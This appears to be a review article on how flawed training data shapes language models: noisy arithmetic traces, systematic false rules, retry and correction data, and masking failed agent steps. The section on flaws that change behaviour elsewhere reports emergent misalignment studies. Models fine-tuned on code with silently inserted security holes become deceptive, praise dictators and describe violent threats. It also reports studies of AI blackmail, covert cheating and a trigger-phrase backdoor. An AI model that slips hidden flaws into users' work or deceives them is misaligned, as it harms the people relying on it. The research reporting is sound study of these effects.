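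With static noise, the model still learned addition perfectly when Havrilla and Iyer changed 70% of the digits in every training trace, and failed only at 90%. The random-digit test by Li and colleagues later gave a similar result in a much larger model. Static noise did more harm when the task was to find the median of a list. At high noise levels, the model could still pick out the middle number of an odd-length list, but it often failed to average the two middle numbers of an even-length one, and its accuracy fell to about half. Noise also did more harm in multiplication and division than in addition, because the printout for those tasks gives the results of smaller sums without their working.

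Dynamic noise, where an error carries through the rest of the calculation, did far more damage. At intensities above 0.3 the model could not reliably learn when or how to halve a number in the median problems, and above 0.5 it failed every task. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can ignore a local error because the earlier lines still imply the right value. With dynamic noise, every line after the error is consistent with the wrong value.

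That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, and the two noise levels are not on the same scale. A static level of 0.5 changes half the digits. At a dynamic level of 0.5, the program has a 3% chance of producing five values in a row without changing one, and each change alters what follows. Dynamic noise also made some traces much longer. The experiment shows that an error does more harm when later steps build on it, but it doesn't separate the effect of a wrong chain of logic from that of having more wrong text.

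Errors that realistic solutions contain also do harm when they spread. For Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, the starting point was 601 wrong solutions by OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They identified six common errors:

- a miscalculation
- an invented number
- a wrong operator, such as multiplying instead of dividing
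- a number from the problem in the wrong place
- an unnecessary step
- a missing step

They then inserted one such error into each correct solution to GSM8K word problems and recalculated everything after it. Averaged over all versions of the experiment, the share of test problems that the fine-tuned model solved within two tries fell from 43.6% when all the solutions were correct to 13.8% when every solution contained an error. An error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last, as one would expect if the damage grows with the amount of text that depends on the error. The team did not test errors that did not carry into later steps, so this result supports Havrilla and Iyer only indirectly.

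The most harmful version paired correct working with a wrong final answer. It lowered accuracy more than wrong working with a matching wrong answer did. Wrong working with the right answer did the least harm. The test marks only the final answer, so a model that learns to write an answer unconnected to its working will fail however well it reasons.

Reinforcement learning on uncorrupted problems repaired nearly all of this damage. The models reached about 60% regardless of their earlier training data, and the one that started worst finished only 1.8 points below the one that started from clean data. In another version, the team began with just eight wrong sums, such as "655 + 115 = 26", set out in the expected format. The model then reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that the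 model learned mainly the layout from fine-tuning and learned the arithmetic from the rewards. That would also explain why wrong sums worked as well as right ones. Their evidence comes from one small model and one set of fairly easy problems, and it applies only where a reward checks the skill that the errors damaged.

Even an error in a single step does some harm. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on worked solutions in which one step came from a different puzzle. The model learned more slowly and scored lower than it did with clean solutions, though it still scored higher than before fine-tuning. Shuffling all the steps did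 more harm.

### Errors that keep the same form

Random errors largely cancel out over many examples, as the random-digit results suggest, but an error that follows a rule pulls the model away from the right answer every time.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models trained from scratch. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version, the errors were random. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with false rules.

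Much of the difference may come from a split vote. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the right solution and spreads the other half over the wrong ones. With about twelve possible errors per problem, each gets around 4%, and the right solution wins easily. With a single false rule, the contest is even. Krestnikov therefore also measured the probability of the right solution against all the wrong ones together:

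share = P(right) / (P(right) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the correct solution a share of 50%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule, so it had a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors but none over errors that consistently followed the false rule. The smaller models showed no such preference on this data.

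Another experiment, with models of 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, varied how predictable the errors were. When the choice of wrong answer depended on a digit in the problem, the right answer's share was 43% to 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when the errors were random. But in the 474-million-parameter model, the right answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the rule selected.

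With one false rule, however, the model still preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs. That rule altered only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov did not measure why the result differed, but this was also the most local of the consistent errors. The model preferred solutions that followed a false rule more often when they were more common. It preferred them in 72% of pairs when they outnumbered correct ones by three to two, and in 90% when the ratio was four to one.

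The knights-and-knaves experiment shows how errors that look random can still contain a pattern. In this part of the study, Xie and colleagues trained models on puzzles and final answers without any working. To make a wrong answer to a puzzle with N people, they picked a random number from 1 to N and switched that many people's roles. Llama3-8B got better at new puzzles even when all its training answers were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, the more capable model, did not improve on five-person puzzles under the same conditions and got worse at easier ones with two to four people. It improved only when at most half its training answers were wrong.

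Xie and colleagues suggest that a model may learn from the roles that are still correct. An answer that gives one person out of five the wrong role is wrong as a whole, but it contains four correct conclusions. But their recipe makes wrong roles more common than right ones. If every number from 1 to 5 is equally likely, the recipe switches three people on average, so only 40% of the roles in a wrong answer are correct. It switches everybody in one answer out of five, so the exact opposite of the truth is the most common single answer, and a capable model could learn to give it. When half the training answers are fully correct, 70% of all roles are right and the correct answer is by far the most common.

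It is less clear why Llama3-8B improved. The team thinks it learned to reason, citing the gradual rise in its scores over many passes through the data. But Llama had solved very few of these puzzles before training, so learning to give every person a role in the expected format would have raised its score even if it guessed the roles. A guess solves a two-person puzzle a quarter of the time. GPT-4o-mini already solved 63% of two-person puzzles, so learning the format could help it less and learning wrong roles could hurt it more.

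Public code contains many errors that recur in the same form. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on code models, gives the example of urllib2, a module for fetching web pages that exists in Python 2 but not in Python 3. Old programs import it in the same way whatever they are for, and a model trained on them may import it in a new program for a different task. Fourteen of the reviewed papers connect incorrect, incomplete or obsolete training code with incorrect output, and ten connect vulnerable training code with insecure output.

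The strength of this evidence varies. In one controlled experiment, a model wrote correct code more often when programs that would not compile were removed from its pretraining data and the amount of training was held fixed. In another study, removing syntax errors reduced the share of invalid programs only from 7.13% to 6.68%. One group found that the coding assistant Copilot reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than the repaired versions. Another found that a training collection contained 19,944 files whose later versions fix known vulnerabilities. The clearest case of cause and effect is a deliberate attack in which researchers planted malicious hardware designs alongside a trigger phrase, and the model reproduced the designs when the phrase appeared. He et al. warn that the number of papers on a problem measures how much attention it has received, not how strong the effect is.

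These findings need not conflict with those of Ahmad and colleagues, whose model did at least as well after training on programs that failed their tests. Those programs were attempts at hard problems, accompanied by reasoning, and a program that fails a test may still contain most of the right algorithm. A call to an obsolete module, by contrast, teaches a model nothing useful about fetching a web page today. Vulnerable code is also harder to filter out, because it can pass ordinary tests. One group in the review got better results, in both security and correctness, from a hand-checked set of security fixes than from an unchecked set about 19 times as large.

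### Flaws that change behaviour elsewhere

Training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly outside programming, whereas learning to use an obsolete module presumably harms only the programs it writes. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions that the researchers had selected, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment*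 (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the assistant gave the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a security class. After this training, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. In terms of the formula, the answer y and its weights hardly changed, but the different prompt x changed what the model learned from that answer. Slipping a security hole into an unsuspecting user's program deceives the user, whereas writing an insecure program for a class is what the user asked for. Inoculation prompts deliberately use this difference.

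Results from a replication fit the idea that the model had learned to deceive. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on secure code and another on insecure code. The largest difference between them was in deception, which was 23.1 percentage points higher after insecure code. On the team's own test of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, the difference was 13.4 points. In this test, models complete neutral sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, and described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

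Most models did not react this way. Of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest, became misaligned in both of their training runs. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had on average acquired 93% of the insecure coding skill before any broader change became detectable. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the change became detectable at step 8 of 40. Stopping there would have produced a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves much like the one trained on secure code. A developer who checks only whether the model has learned the task could easily train past that point.

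Researchers still debate why training on bad code affects a model's answers on other subjects. In one account that Nadaf describes, the model treats the examples as evidence about who is writing. Careless or malicious code suggests a careless or malicious author, and the model then writes as that author on other subjects too. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by having the model read identical answers, introduced once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. The differences in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that separate the two characters. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is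 good evidence that the one model tested already had the relevant character before fine-tuning. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so the experiment doesn't show that this method can prevent the broader misalignment while preserving the narrow behaviour.

Nadaf also repeated the classroom comparison. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the classroom version did, in 69% of the groups of test questions. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the classroom version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The classroom request therefore did not protect this model. Misalignment was rare in both cases, which makes a difference hard to measure, but rewording the request may not protect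 every model.

Training documents can also describe bad behaviour by someone other than the model. Earlier in 2026, Tice and colleagues had reported that training on stories and articles about misaligned AI made models choose misaligned actions more often. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether this effect survives later training. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses a harmful or deceptive action, trained another on the same number in which it chooses a good one, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

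Some of the harm remained. On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the copy trained on bad AI behaviour chose the worst actions and the copy trained on good behaviour chose the best. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on questions drawn from a textbook. In more realistic conversations, the two copies mostly scored about the same, but the one trained on good behaviour was less prone to blackmail, and the one trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On every conversation test, both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. When the three copies worked as agents on tasks where they could cheat or break rules in secret, they did not differ significantly on average.

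OpenAI speculates that documents about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later, whichever way the stories end. The researchers also note that 340 million tokens of such documents may have been too few to have a lasting effect. The documents describe what some other AI did and why, whereas the insecure code in Betley's examples appears as the assistant's own reply to a user. OpenAI's experiments did not cover training on such replies, so they give no reason to expect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would also undo emergent misalignment.

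## Mistakes followed at once by their corrections

Errors do the most harm when later steps build on them, and retry data prevents this by correcting each error at once. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, explain the appeal of such data with an example from self-driving cars. A program trained only on correct driving gradually drifted on a real road until it straddled the edge of its lane, and nothing in its training had shown it how to get back. The engineers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's view during training and teaching the program to steer back to the centre. Similarly, a language model trained only on correct solutions has not been shown how to recover after its first wrong step.

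### False starts in computer-written problems

Ye and colleagues wanted errors and corrections they could be sure of, so they had a program write the problems. Each problem lists relations between quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studio, and asks for one of those quantities. To keep the arithmetic easy, only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The hard part is ordering the steps, because the solver can calculate a quantity only after calculating everything it depends on. In each step, the solver names a quantity and then calculates it. The most common mistake models make is to name a quantity before they can calculate it.

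The inserted errors imitate this mistake. Before a correct step, the program writes the name of a randomly chosen quantity that the solver can't calculate yet, followed by the go-back marker. It does this with a fixed probability, the retry rate, and may do it several times before the same step. At a retry rate of 0.5, a solution has an average of one false start per step (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1). The false starts are short because each ends before any calculation.

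The team trained small models from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and false starts take up tokens, so models with a higher retry rate saw fewer problems. In the easier version of the task, the training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hardest tests needed 23. In the harder version, the training problems needed at most 21 and the hardest tests needed 32. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct.

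The table shows the average percentage of correct solutions over all the tests, and the percentage on one of the hardest.

| Retry rate | All tests | All tests, errors masked | 23 operations | 23 operations, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | – | 78.3 | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.4 | 96.4 | – | 90.2 | – |
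| 0.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

At a retry rate of 0.5, the average share of wrong solutions fell from 8.2% to 2.5%, even though the model was trained on fewer problems. Masking the false starts changed the average by at most 0.2 points. Each score is the best of four, from two training runs and two ways of generating answers. This makes all the models look slightly better than they are, but the effect is much too small to explain the differences on the hardest tests.

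### Why the model does not copy the errors

In principle, unmasked retry data trains the model to write false starts, because the loss includes them. At a retry rate of 0.2, the training solutions had about one false start for every four steps, but the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. At a rate of 0.5, they went back two to four times per problem, and masking reduced that number.

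Ye and colleagues explain this by the errors being spread over many different steps, as in Krestnikov's experiment with random errors. Suppose that at some point in a solution, two possible next steps are correct and eight are errors. Half of the training solutions continue with a correct step and half with an error, split evenly within each group. Each correct step then has a probability of 0.25 and each error 0.0625, so a model that always writes the most probable step will never write an error here.

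The result depends on how the model picks its next token. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, it makes a false start half the time. Many systems sharpen the probabilities first, by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1, where T is a number called the temperature. With T = 0.5, the share of errors in this example falls to

8 × 0.0625² / (2 × 0.25² + 8 × 0.0625²) = 0.2

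Ye and colleagues generated answers with two methods that favour probable text. One always takes the most probable token, and the other, beam search, compares several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable ones.

The argument fails if the error is always the same. A single error that appears in half of the solutions has a probability of 0.5, twice that of either correct option, so the model will write it every time. More generally, with retry rate r, k equally likely correct options and n equally likely errors, a correct option is the most probable if

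(1 − r) / k > r / n

With two correct options and one error, this holds only for retry rates below one third. At a rate of 0.2, each correct option has a probability of 0.4, so even a systematic error is less likely than either of them.

Retry data also follows each error with the correct step, which Krestnikov's false rules did not. A model that learned the whole pattern would write the systematic error, go back and then write the correct step, so it would waste some text but could still reach the right answer. Masking the errors in training should keep the model from learning to write them.

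### Errors made from later steps

Outside such artificial problems, somebody has to write a plausible error and know that it is wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore tried an easier method that needs only a correct solution. They took a quantity from a later step, named it too early and added the marker. Some of these are not really errors, because the solver could already have calculated the quantity.

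The fake errors helped in small numbers. The model trained without errors had an average score of 91.8%. With fake errors, the average was 94.1% at a retry rate of 0.05, 95.5% at 0.1 and 95.1% at 0.2, close to the results with real errors. At 0.5 it fell to 74.6%.

Copying the fake errors can't be the main reason for the collapse, because masking them in the loss left the average at 73.1%. The marker after each error still counted in the loss, so the model learned to backtrack from steps that were sometimes correct. This probably gets worse towards the end of a solution, where few later steps remain to choose from and the same useful quantities are rejected repeatedly.

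In another version, the team drew the false start from any quantity in the problem that the solution had not yet mentioned, including irrelevant ones. This helped less, with a best average of 93.5%. Ye and colleagues suggest that errors from later steps teach the model not to skip steps, which is the mistake it is most likely to make.

In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a model that turns questions into database queries. They had GPT-4o write reasoning steps for 9,135 questions with known queries. Then they inserted steps from elsewhere in the same solution as errors, each followed by a go-back marker and the correct step. OpenCoder 1.5B, a small open model for code, gave the right result up to 4 percentage points more often after this training than after the same training without errors. On average, the model was also less confident about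 the tokens it went on to correct than about the corrections.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

All the models in the table were trained on retry data from the start. Many developers adapt a finished model with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Ye and colleagues tried this on the model pretrained without errors, using a retry rate of 0.2.

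| Training | Errors unmasked | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8 | – |
| Then LoRA, smallest size | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Then LoRA, second-largest size | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Then full fine-tuning | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2 | 96.3 |

The smallest LoRA made the model worse, and masking prevented most of the damage. With so few parameters to train, the model apparently learned to make false starts more easily than it learned to recover from them. Larger LoRAs raised its score by at most one point. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining and gave no better results than pretraining on retry data for the same total number of tokens. Raczkowska and colleagues also found that LoRA did not teach their model to correct itself.

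Detecting errors took far less training. Ye and colleagues took the model trained on error-free data and added a small classifier that reads its internal activity just after it names a quantity. The classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether that quantity could be calculated yet. One version was trained on only 0.25% as much text as the model's pretraining used.

The team then used the classifier while the model wrote its solutions. Whenever the classifier flagged an error, the model returned to the end of the previous sentence and tried again. On one of the hardest tests, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with 95% for a model pretrained on retry data. A second attempt by the same model differs from the first only by chance. The classifier was also much worse at detecting the errors that mattered most, catching only about 60% of the cases in which the model itself had named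 a quantity too early.

### Corrections in ordinary mathematics

*Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested training on corrections before Ye and colleagues did. The team collected wrong solutions from several language models and had GPT-4 point out the wrong step, explain it and finish the solution correctly. In one of the examples they gave GPT-4 to follow, a man spends $2,000 making a film and sells 50,000 copies at a profit of $9 each. The wrong solution gives his profit as $450,000, and the correction subtracts the $2,000. The team kept only corrections that reached the right answer. They also checked 50 by hand and judged four poor.

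In this design, the prompt contains the wrong solution and the answer is the correction, so the model never learns to write the error. The models were tested on solving new problems rather than correcting solutions, so any benefit had to carry over from correcting to solving.

Adding corrections to ordinary correct solutions raised accuracy for all five models on all five tests, mostly by one to three points. LLaMA-2-70B went from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K. Part of the gain came from having more data. When An and colleagues trained both versions on the same number of tokens, the version with corrections led by 1.4 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 1.5 for LLaMA-2-13B. On a test of 1,319 problems, 1.4 points is about 18 problems, which could be chance in a single comparison. But with equal numbers of examples, all but the smallest of the five models still did better with corrections.

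Most of these runs used a form of LoRA. As the team added corrections for new questions, the scores of fully fine-tuned models kept rising, but those of the LoRA models barely changed. This agrees with what Ye and colleagues later found.

In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) put the error into the answer itself, as in retry data. Some of the wrong solutions came from LLaMA3-8B, the model they wanted to improve. GPT-4o wrote the others, deliberately making the types of error that such models tend to make, most often misreading the question. The team cut off each wrong solution after its first wrong step. GPT-4o then added a sentence or two explaining the error and either repaired the step or started again with a different method. The team discarded any example that ended in a wrong answer.

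| Training data for LLaMA3-8B | Examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own correct solutions | 86,520 | 67.3 | 21.1 |
| Correct solutions by GPT-4o | 88,620 | 72.1 | 31.8 |
| LEMMA | 88,900 | 79.2 | 38.3 |
| LEMMA, with only the model's own errors | about 90,000 | 74.3 | 32.1 |
| LEMMA, without fresh starts | about 90,000 | 75.7 | 34.1 |
| LEMMA, with wrong solutions left uncut | – | 69.4 | 22.8 |

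The fairest comparison is with GPT-4o's correct solutions, because GPT-4o also wrote the corrections. LEMMA's lead on MATH was 6.5 points, and 5.1 points for DeepSeekMath-7B, a model specialised in mathematics.

In the last row, the correction came only after the wrong solution had continued past its first error. The MATH score fell to 22.8, well below the score from training on correct solutions alone. A correction at the end apparently does not undo the harm from the steps built on the error.

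Training on correct solutions alone can produce similar gains. Pan and colleagues also trained LLaMA3-8B on about 90,700 correct solutions from DART-Math, a dataset with more solutions for harder problems. The model scored 42.6 on MATH, higher than when it was trained on LEMMA. When they weighted their corrections towards hard problems in the same way, the score rose to 44.8. Different models wrote the two datasets, so the 2.2-point advantage over DART-Math may not come from the corrections.

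### Inserted errors and natural ones

Wu and colleagues tested whether training on inserted errors teaches a model to correct its own errors. They used four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku, where a program can check every step. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four errors. They masked each error and followed it with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on this mixture, and another copy of each on clean solutions only.

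The errors helped much less than in Ye's experiment. In multiplication, accuracy rose by less than five points. In Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, and not at all for Gemma-3.

To find out why, the team cut solutions off just after their first error and had the models continue. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural errors, which came from the copy trained on clean solutions. In multiplication, Gemma-3 recognised 83% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%, whereas it corrected 99% of inserted ones. After recognising a mistake, it often wrote the same wrong step again.

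The error generator could produce most of the mistakes that the models actually made. Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from it at each of 100 places where a model had gone wrong in multiplication. For each of the three models, the samples included the model's exact error in at least 95 of the 100 cases. Inserted and natural errors differed in where they occurred. An inserted error lands in a random place, usually one where the model would have got the step right, so it stands out. A natural error occurs where the model assigns the wrong step the highest probability. A model that works out 17 × 6 as 112 is likely to get 112 again when it checks. The classifier that Ye and colleagues trained had the same weakness, and its accuracy fell from 99% to about 60% on the model's own mistakes.

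Inserted errors may have worked so well for Ye and colleagues partly because of scale. Their easier task alone used about 51 million passages of text, each up to 768 tokens long, while Wu and colleagues trained on 40,000 solutions. The kind of error may matter too. A model that names a quantity too early can correct itself by choosing another of the available options, but a model that multiplies wrongly has to calculate better the second time.

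If natural errors are the problem, one remedy is to train on them. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) takes a model's own failed attempts up to the error and pairs each with a continuation that reaches the right answer. *InT* (2026) has a model compare its failed attempt with a reference solution, find the wrong step and propose a single replacement. On 334 hard problems, the model succeeded more often when it continued from the replacement than when it started over or was given a hint. But LEMMA did worse with only the model's own errors than with a mixture that included GPT-4o's. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety.

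### Models that already check their work

The models in most of these experiments rarely corrected themselves before training. Current reasoning models write long traces in which they check results and change their approach, so they have less to learn from corrections. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that seven models trained on preference pairs built around correcting single steps gained an average of 1.36 points of accuracy on MATH and 0.87 on GSM8K when the training included an explanation of each error. Some models gained less than others, and the paper suggests that these models already corrected themselves more often.

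The checking may also matter less than its length suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first answers in eight reasoning models' traces with their final answers, and concludes that the first answer matters most. After reaching an answer, the models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would have been more useful.

The most direct test on such models is in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), which used three sizes of Qwen3, a model that can write a long reasoning trace before answering. The researchers cut off 50 traces per model after an error and had the model continue. The models recovered in 48.5% to 66% of attempts, and in 74.5% to 88.5% when the prompt included a worked solution. But when asked whether a partial trace was correct so far, they flagged at most 25.5% of the wrong ones, even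 with the worked solution. Ye and colleagues had found detection easier than correction, but for these models correction was easier. A reasoning model can recover by solving the problem again, without locating the error.

Qiu and Agarwal then trained the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models on corrections of the models' own errors. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, marked the error and wrote an instruction for fixing it. A copy of the Qwen model that could see the worked solution then wrote the correction. Training on these corrections replaced a quarter, half or all of the training in which the model learns to match the next-token predictions of a copy that can see the solution.

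The models learned to predict the corrections, and their loss on new corrections fell as the share of corrections in the training rose. Yet after 48 updates, every version trained with corrections was worse at recovering from an error than the version trained without them. When the models trained only on corrections, the smaller model's average score on five mathematics competitions fell 7.25 points below its level before training, and the larger model's fell 2.42 points.

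This small pilot used corrections for about 100 problems per model and tested recovery on only 25 or 20 others, about nine in ten of which the models could already solve. More data or harder problems might still help. The lower scores on the competition problems are better evidence of harm, because those tests were larger and the smaller model's drop was considerable.

Training a reasoning model to abandon wrong work can also make it too ready to abandon correct work. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to check a draft solution in its prompt and start afresh if the draft was wrong. Wrong drafts then misled it less often, but its accuracy fell substantially when the draft was correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) instead puts the error in a prefill, the start of the model's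 own answer, which the model has to continue.

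## Errors the model reads but is not trained to write

Loss masking leaves an error in the text but does not train the model to write it. Researchers have used it mostly to train agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps. At each step the agent writes its reasoning and an action, such as a command, and a computer executes the action and returns the output. A run can have dozens of steps, so a run with a few mistakes still contains plenty of usable text.

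Suppose an online shop's program should take 10% off a price of 100, but returns 110 instead of 90. The table shows an agent's failed attempt to fix the program, with the agent's reasoning left out. The agent changed the divisor when it should have changed a plus to a minus.

| Part of the run | Text | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The discounted price is 110 instead of 90 | 0 |
| Search | `grep -n pct shop.py` | 1 |
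| Output | `return price + price * pct / 100` | 0 |
| Wrong edit: command | `sed -i` | 0 |
| Wrong edit: change | `s/100/10/` | 0 |
| Wrong edit: file | `shop.py` | 0 |
| Test | `pytest` | 1 |
| Output | Expected 90, got 200 | 0 |
| Undoing the edit | `git checkout shop.py` | 1 |
| Output | Updated 1 path | 0 |
| Submission with no repair | `submit` | 0 |

Ordinary agent training already gives the task and the outputs a weight of zero, because the agent does not write them. Masking also gives the wrong edit and the empty submission a weight of zero. Only the "10" in the edit is wrong, but the methods described below mask or keep each step as a whole, so the rest of the command is masked too. The model can then learn to undo the edit after seeing a price of 200, without learning to make it.

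However, masking does not make the wrong edit less likely. A model that would have made it before training may well still make it afterwards, and only a penalty on the failed step would discourage it.

### Masking the harmful steps of failed runs

SWE-smith is a collection of about 25,000 runs by software agents, and 61% of the runs fail the final tests. The usual filter would discard every failed run. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, checked 20 failed runs by hand and judged at most 24% of the steps to be mistakes. In most of the other steps, the agent was doing something useful or harmless, such as finding and reading files.

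The team took 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed ones. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the steps as good, unnecessary or harmful, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. The team then masked the harmful steps in the failed runs. Labelling 5,000 runs cost $660, or about 13 cents each.

JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post by the same team, describes two other ways to use a failed run. A developer could cut the run off at the first mistake, which discards the good steps that follow, or delete the mistakes, which leaves a record of a run that never happened. In the example above, deleting the edit would leave the price of 200 unexplained.

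The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real issues from public Python projects. Each trained model attempted the whole test seven times. The rows for training on failed runs alone combine results from several training runs.

| Training data | Issues solved, average (%) | Solved at least once in seven attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | – |
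| Failed runs | 28.5 | 42.3 |
| Failed runs, masked | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| Successful and failed runs | 28.5 | 43.8 |
| Successful runs | 30.9 | 45.8 |
| Successful runs, and failed runs masked | 32.2 | 45.8 |
| Successful and failed runs, both masked | 29.4 | 41.2 |

Training on failed runs alone quadrupled the score. JetBrains Research attributes this to the strength of the model that produced them, since the student learns better ways of reasoning and using tools whether or not the final repair works. Adding the failed runs to the successful ones lowered the score without masking but raised it with masking, a difference of 3.7 points on the same runs.

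The 1.3-point gain over successful runs alone is less certain. Slinko and colleagues found that two models trained identically except for the random seed differed by 1.1 points on average. They repeated the training only for the failed runs. Three unmasked models scored between 27.7% and 29.1%, and two masked ones scored 29.5% and 29.8%. The share of issues solved at least once was the same with and without the masked failed runs, so the extra data may have made the model more consistent without extending the range of issues it could solve.

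The critic found only 28% of the harmful steps among the 444 steps that the team labelled by hand, and about 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. Most of the harmful steps therefore stayed in the loss, but masking the others apparently still helped.

When the team also masked the flagged steps in the successful runs, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. The critic had flagged 4.1% of the steps in those runs, compared with 7.1% in the failed ones. Successful runs probably contain fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. The critic also had instructions to compare each step with the shortest correct path and mark steps that moved away from it as harmful, although an agent often has to open a few irrelevant files before it finds the right one. It would still be surprising if masking one step in 25 lowered the score by almost three points, so part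 of the drop may be chance.

### Errors that the computer reports

Agents also make errors that can be found without a critic, because the computer returns an error message. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the output for such messages and masked the steps that caused them. They made an exception for errors from reproducing a bug or running tests, where the error message is often what the agent is looking for.

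They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on about 18,000 runs, of which some 14,000 had solved the issue and the rest had found the right files but failed to repair them. Masking raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 40.2% to 42.2%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 50.4% to 52.6%. These models trained on short runs before long ones; without that ordering, masking added 2.4 and 3.0 points. Most of the runs were successful, so masking successful runs does not always do harm, although it did with the critic. Many mistakes produce no error message, including the wrong edit in the shop example, but a good step seldom produces one.

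*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an even narrower rule, which masks only the steps that triggered a formatting error. Training the model for one pass on 6,548 of its own successful runs raised its score from about 11% to about 20%. Badly formatted commands had been its main problem, but it is unclear how much the masking contributed because there was no unmasked version for comparison.

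The comparison in *RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates the parts most clearly. The paper trained two small Qwen3 models as agents that analyse satellite data, using 12 tasks, and tested them on 176 others. The agents write Python code that calls specialised tools, for example to analyse land temperatures. The computer flags a step as an error if the code fails or breaks a rule about the tools.

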